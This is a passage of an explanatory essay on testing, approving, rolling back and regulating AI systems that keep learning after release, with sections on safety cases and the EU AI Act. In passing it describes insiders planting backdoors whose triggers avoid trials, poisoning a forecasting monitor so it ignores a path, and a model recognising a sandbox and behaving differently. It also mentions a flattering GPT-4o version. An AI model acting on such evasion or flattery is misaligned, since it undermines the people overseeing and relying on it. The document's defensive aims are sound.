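| Medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
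| Legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| News | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |

Average accuracy would have hidden much of this. The medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. The news update taught the model a different rule from the intended one. In the training questions, business was always option C and science and technology was always option D, so the model learned to favour C on unrelated subjects. Shuffling the options cut the changes outside the declared area to 7.9%.

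Another remedy, called anchoring, worked better. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

training loss = error on the new task + β × average difference from the old model on ordinary requests

A larger β holds the model closer to its old behaviour. In a test with written answers, six updates to two models each changed between 9.1% and 35.2% of answers outside their declared areas without anchoring. With anchoring, they changed between 1.6% and 3.4%, so all six stayed within a 5% limit.

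Checking such a limit can take few requests. If 149 random requests from outside the declared area show no change, engineers can be 95% confident that the new version changes less than 2% of decisions there. But if they keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks good, they give a bad version many chances to pass. In a simulation, an ordinary test used repeatedly passed 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. Usama and Qadir's test allows for repeated checking and needs 172 requests if it finds no changes.

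The limit catches drift and any tampering, by an attacker or insider, that changes many answers. It misses poisoning inside the declared area, where the shop expects answers to change, and a backdoor that affects one request in a million. An average can also hide a large change. One update meant to alter particular facts changed only 5.3% of decisions elsewhere, but about 90% of the answers about similar subjects.

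The permitted changes also add up, so 20 updates with a 5% limit each could together change every decision. The shop would reach that point in about five months, and Composer could in four days. Comparing the current version directly with the original avoids the problem.

No update passed for open-ended chat. Even without an update, processing the same requests in batches of a different size changed the substance of 11% to 21% of a model's replies, because it causes tiny rounding differences. The shop could therefore apply the limit to whether its assistant grants a refund, but not to everything the assistant writes.

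### Approval, trial release and rollback

Two people now approve the update by using their cryptographic keys to sign a hash of the weights, the list of training data and the test results. The shop's servers run only versions with both signatures, which stops a lone insider from swapping the weights after the tests. The signatures don't help against training data that someone poisoned earlier.

The new version can first run in shadow, receiving copies of real requests while the approved version answers the customers. The shop then gives it to perhaps 1% of customers. Real customers ask things that testers didn't think of, so a trial may reveal drift that the tests missed. A small shop learns little this way. With 1,000 conversations a day, only ten would involve the new version, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would take nearly three years to appear on average. A provider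 with 10 million conversations a day would see the same fault about ten times a day in a 1% trial.

Trials also work poorly against people who know about them. A malicious user can wait for the full release before exploiting what the system has learned, and an insider who planted a backdoor can make sure its trigger doesn't appear during the trial. Customers may also like a fault, as they did when OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o.

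If something goes wrong, the shop rolls back to the last approved version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends setting automatic rollback criteria and keeping old versions of prompts, tools and memory as well. Otherwise engineers might combine last month's weights with this week's notes, which nobody has tested together. Rollback limits the damage from drift, users or insiders once somebody notices it, but it can't recover refunds or unsend emails. An insider could also restore an old version with a known flaw, so the two-signature rule should cover rollbacks too.

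Each of these steps delays useful changes as well as harmful ones. The survey suggests strict checks for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read. This seems sensible, although an assistant that only reads can still leak what it has read.

### Exploring what a system could become

Developers can hold back a weekly update until it has been tested, but they can't do this for each change in a system that learns during every conversation, separately for each customer. For such systems, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating the trajectory, meaning how a system's abilities and tendencies change as it learns. Testers would explore possible trajectories before release, and software would forecast each copy's trajectory afterwards.

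Testers run the exploration in sandboxes, closed environments where many copies of the system learn over many sessions. They can write the inputs themselves, including attacks, or simulate customers who react to the system. They can also let the system choose its next task, but it may then recognise the sandbox and behave differently. At regular intervals, they switch off learning and measure how each copy has changed.

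If the shop tested 500 copies in simulation and none became too generous, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of copies would do so under the same conditions. That could still mean nearly 60 of 10,000 copies in use, and real customers may not behave like the simulated ones.

The sandbox also produces training data for a monitor that forecasts how a copy will change. Each example combines a copy's state at one moment, the conversations that followed and its later test results. The monitor might learn to estimate the chance that a copy will be granting too many improper refunds by next week, so the shop could pause that copy's learning before then. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want monitors to report their uncertainty and to flag inputs that look like an attack. They cite a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts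 as evidence accumulates in one conversation, but forecasting months of changes to weights is much harder.

Exploration mainly defends against drift, while forecasting is the more useful of the two against malicious users. Neither does much about insiders, and an insider who could edit the sandbox data might train the monitor to ignore a particular path.

Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that chaos could make the forecasts unreliable, as it does with long-range weather forecasts. If a small error in measuring a copy's state doubled every ten conversations, measuring the state a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 100 conversations, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

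Exploring a system's behaviour in a sandbox may reveal only some of its stable patterns. Randomness in how the system learns might move it out of a weak pattern, but customers' approval could strengthen a bad one. An attacker can deliberately search for inputs that cause bad behaviour the testers never explored, and that behaviour may persist after the attack ends.

They propose designing systems that are easier to evaluate. Some learning rules make copies with different histories more alike over time. Developers can also limit how much a system learns before the next check, or have learning stop automatically when the monitor can no longer predict the system. They concede that these measures are voluntary and that market pressure will persuade only some developers.

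They also reply to several alternative views. One is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple stable patterns. They accept that this may be true and say only experiments can settle it. Another is that users already build agents that nobody could test in advance. They think this supports their approach, because those agents also learn, at least within a conversation.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that when testers explore possible behaviour by fine-tuning and attacking models before release, they ignore what each copy goes on to experience in use. They also consider the traditional practice of testing a learning machine after every step, which works for a few well-defined tasks but not for a general system that learns separately for each user.

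Their answer to people who would rely on existing monitoring tools, such as output filters, is less complete. They argue that filters may miss new abilities or catch them too late, which is plausible for filters that check text. But some controls work whatever the system has learned. If the payment software rejects refunds above €100, the assistant can't grant one, even if it has learned to approve larger refunds.

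### Keeping a safety case current

Controls of this kind are useful in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case uses arguments to connect claims to evidence. The shop might claim that its assistant can't lose more than €10,000 a day. The evidence would be a test of the cap in the payment software, and the argument would be that every refund passes through that software.

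This claim could still hold however much the system learns, whereas a claim that the assistant refuses to reveal customers' addresses might depend on tests of one version. The table shows what could carry over.

| Evidence | After a new note | After a change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the payment cap | Carries over if the software is the same | Carries over if the software is the same |
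| Records of earlier training data | Carry over, but the note needs its own record | Carry over, but the new data needs its own records |
| Tests of refusals | Repeat with the note in place | Repeat |
| Accuracy of a monitoring probe | Check on requests that retrieve the note | Measure again, and perhaps reset the threshold |

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for deciding which assurance work to repeat. When engineers write the original safety case, they also build monitors to check its assumptions. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, a monitor should detect other voices, because the evidence doesn't cover them. When a monitor raises an alarm, or engineers want to change the model, people work out which claims the change affects. Restricting how the system is used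 may be enough. If not, engineers retrain as little of the model as they can and redo the affected parts of the safety case.

The process depends on knowing what a change affects, which is difficult with neural networks. Even when part of a network is frozen, the whole network may behave differently. Picardi and colleagues considered only retraining away from the live system and did not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that learn incrementally. A year later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) still listed as a research question when and how to update a safety case after release.

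*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking claims to live measurements. If improper refunds rose above 2%, for example, the shop could treat the related claim as doubtful until someone had reviewed it. This could catch drift and some attacks, but not a danger that nobody had made a claim about. The paper also points out that many companies build products on a supplier's model, which may change without notice. The shop would need a contract that let it keep the old version until it had tested the new one.

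Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI often amount to an argument, made at release, that tests found no danger. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. A safety case should likewise cover a system from the start of development until its retirement. For a system that learns, it would therefore have to justify the update procedure as well as the current version. Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise. If software rewrites a safety case every five hours, people could easily stop reading it.

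### Laws for products that change

Some laws already let a manufacturer get changes approved in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. They need a new one after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains that a modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose.

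Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it in the original assessment and documented it. The provider of a recruiting tool could therefore plan to retrain it regularly on the latest year's applications and state how much its accuracy may change for different groups. Changes beyond those limits could require a new assessment.

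The provider decides how broadly to describe future changes, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A broad description reduces the need for reassessment but covers more versions that might be unsafe. A permitted change can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to set its alarms. An update that makes the ratings more accurate could make the alarms worse, even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed.

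Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later. For example, a recruiting tool might recommend fewer women, then learn from the resulting hires that women are less suitable. The article also requires suitable measures against attacks that poison training data.

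These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones Article 15 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The text does not name the section that contains Article 43, but conformity assessments check requirements that start on those later dates, so the exception for planned changes will probably matter little before then.

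The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's 2024 guidance recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The FDA reviews these plans itself, whereas many providers of high-risk systems in the EU, including recruiting tools, assess their own systems.

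Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered models that manufacturers freeze before approval and left out learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can still collect data from flights, train a new version on the ground and seek approval for it.

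Under the Digital Omnibus, future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15's requirements on feedback loops, but need not take account of the section with the exception for planned changes. Regulators could therefore adopt those requirements while still insisting on frozen models.

### When nobody can list the changes

A stroke-detection program performs one task, so its manufacturer can say which improvements it expects. The provider of a general-purpose assistant can't, because the assistant might learn tax law from one customer and chemistry from another. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no original conformity assessment either, so regulators lack a baseline for judging a change.

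The EU's guidelines for general-purpose models use computing power as a rough guide to whether another company's modification of a model is significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that they generally presume it is if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few of the modifications that matter here would reach that threshold. Usama and Qadir's medical and legal updates used only 2,000 training examples each, and most of the resulting changes fell outside the declared area.

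Regulating particular uses is more promising. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and it can set limits on how hiring decisions may change. Usama and Qadir's test also works for this kind of output. But an agent with access to a company's files might start ranking job applicants even though no one set it up to do that. CERRE says the current rules are not well suited to this case.

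Wilf-Townsend considers two other possibilities. Regulators could examine individual copies as they change, or they could control how developers let their models learn. Examining every copy would intrude on users' privacy, because what a copy has learned may include their conversations. Controlling the learning process requires less private information and keeps responsibility with the developer, who usually understands the model better than its users do.

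None of the legal models fully suits a general-purpose system, but regulators could combine parts of them. A developer could get its update procedure approved in advance, as with the FDA's plans. It could list what must stay the same rather than every permitted change. For example, the system might have to keep refusing to help with biological weapons and remain unable to send money without a person's approval. The developer would release only frozen, tested versions, as aviation rules require.

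This arrangement would work for weekly updates, and perhaps for updates like Composer's if the developer accepted a slower pace. It wouldn't allow a system to change its weights during conversations. For that, developers would need forecasts like those Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, and nobody has yet shown that such forecasts are reliable enough to replace tests. Until then, an operator that wants such a system could restrict it to tasks where even its worst behaviour would do little harm.
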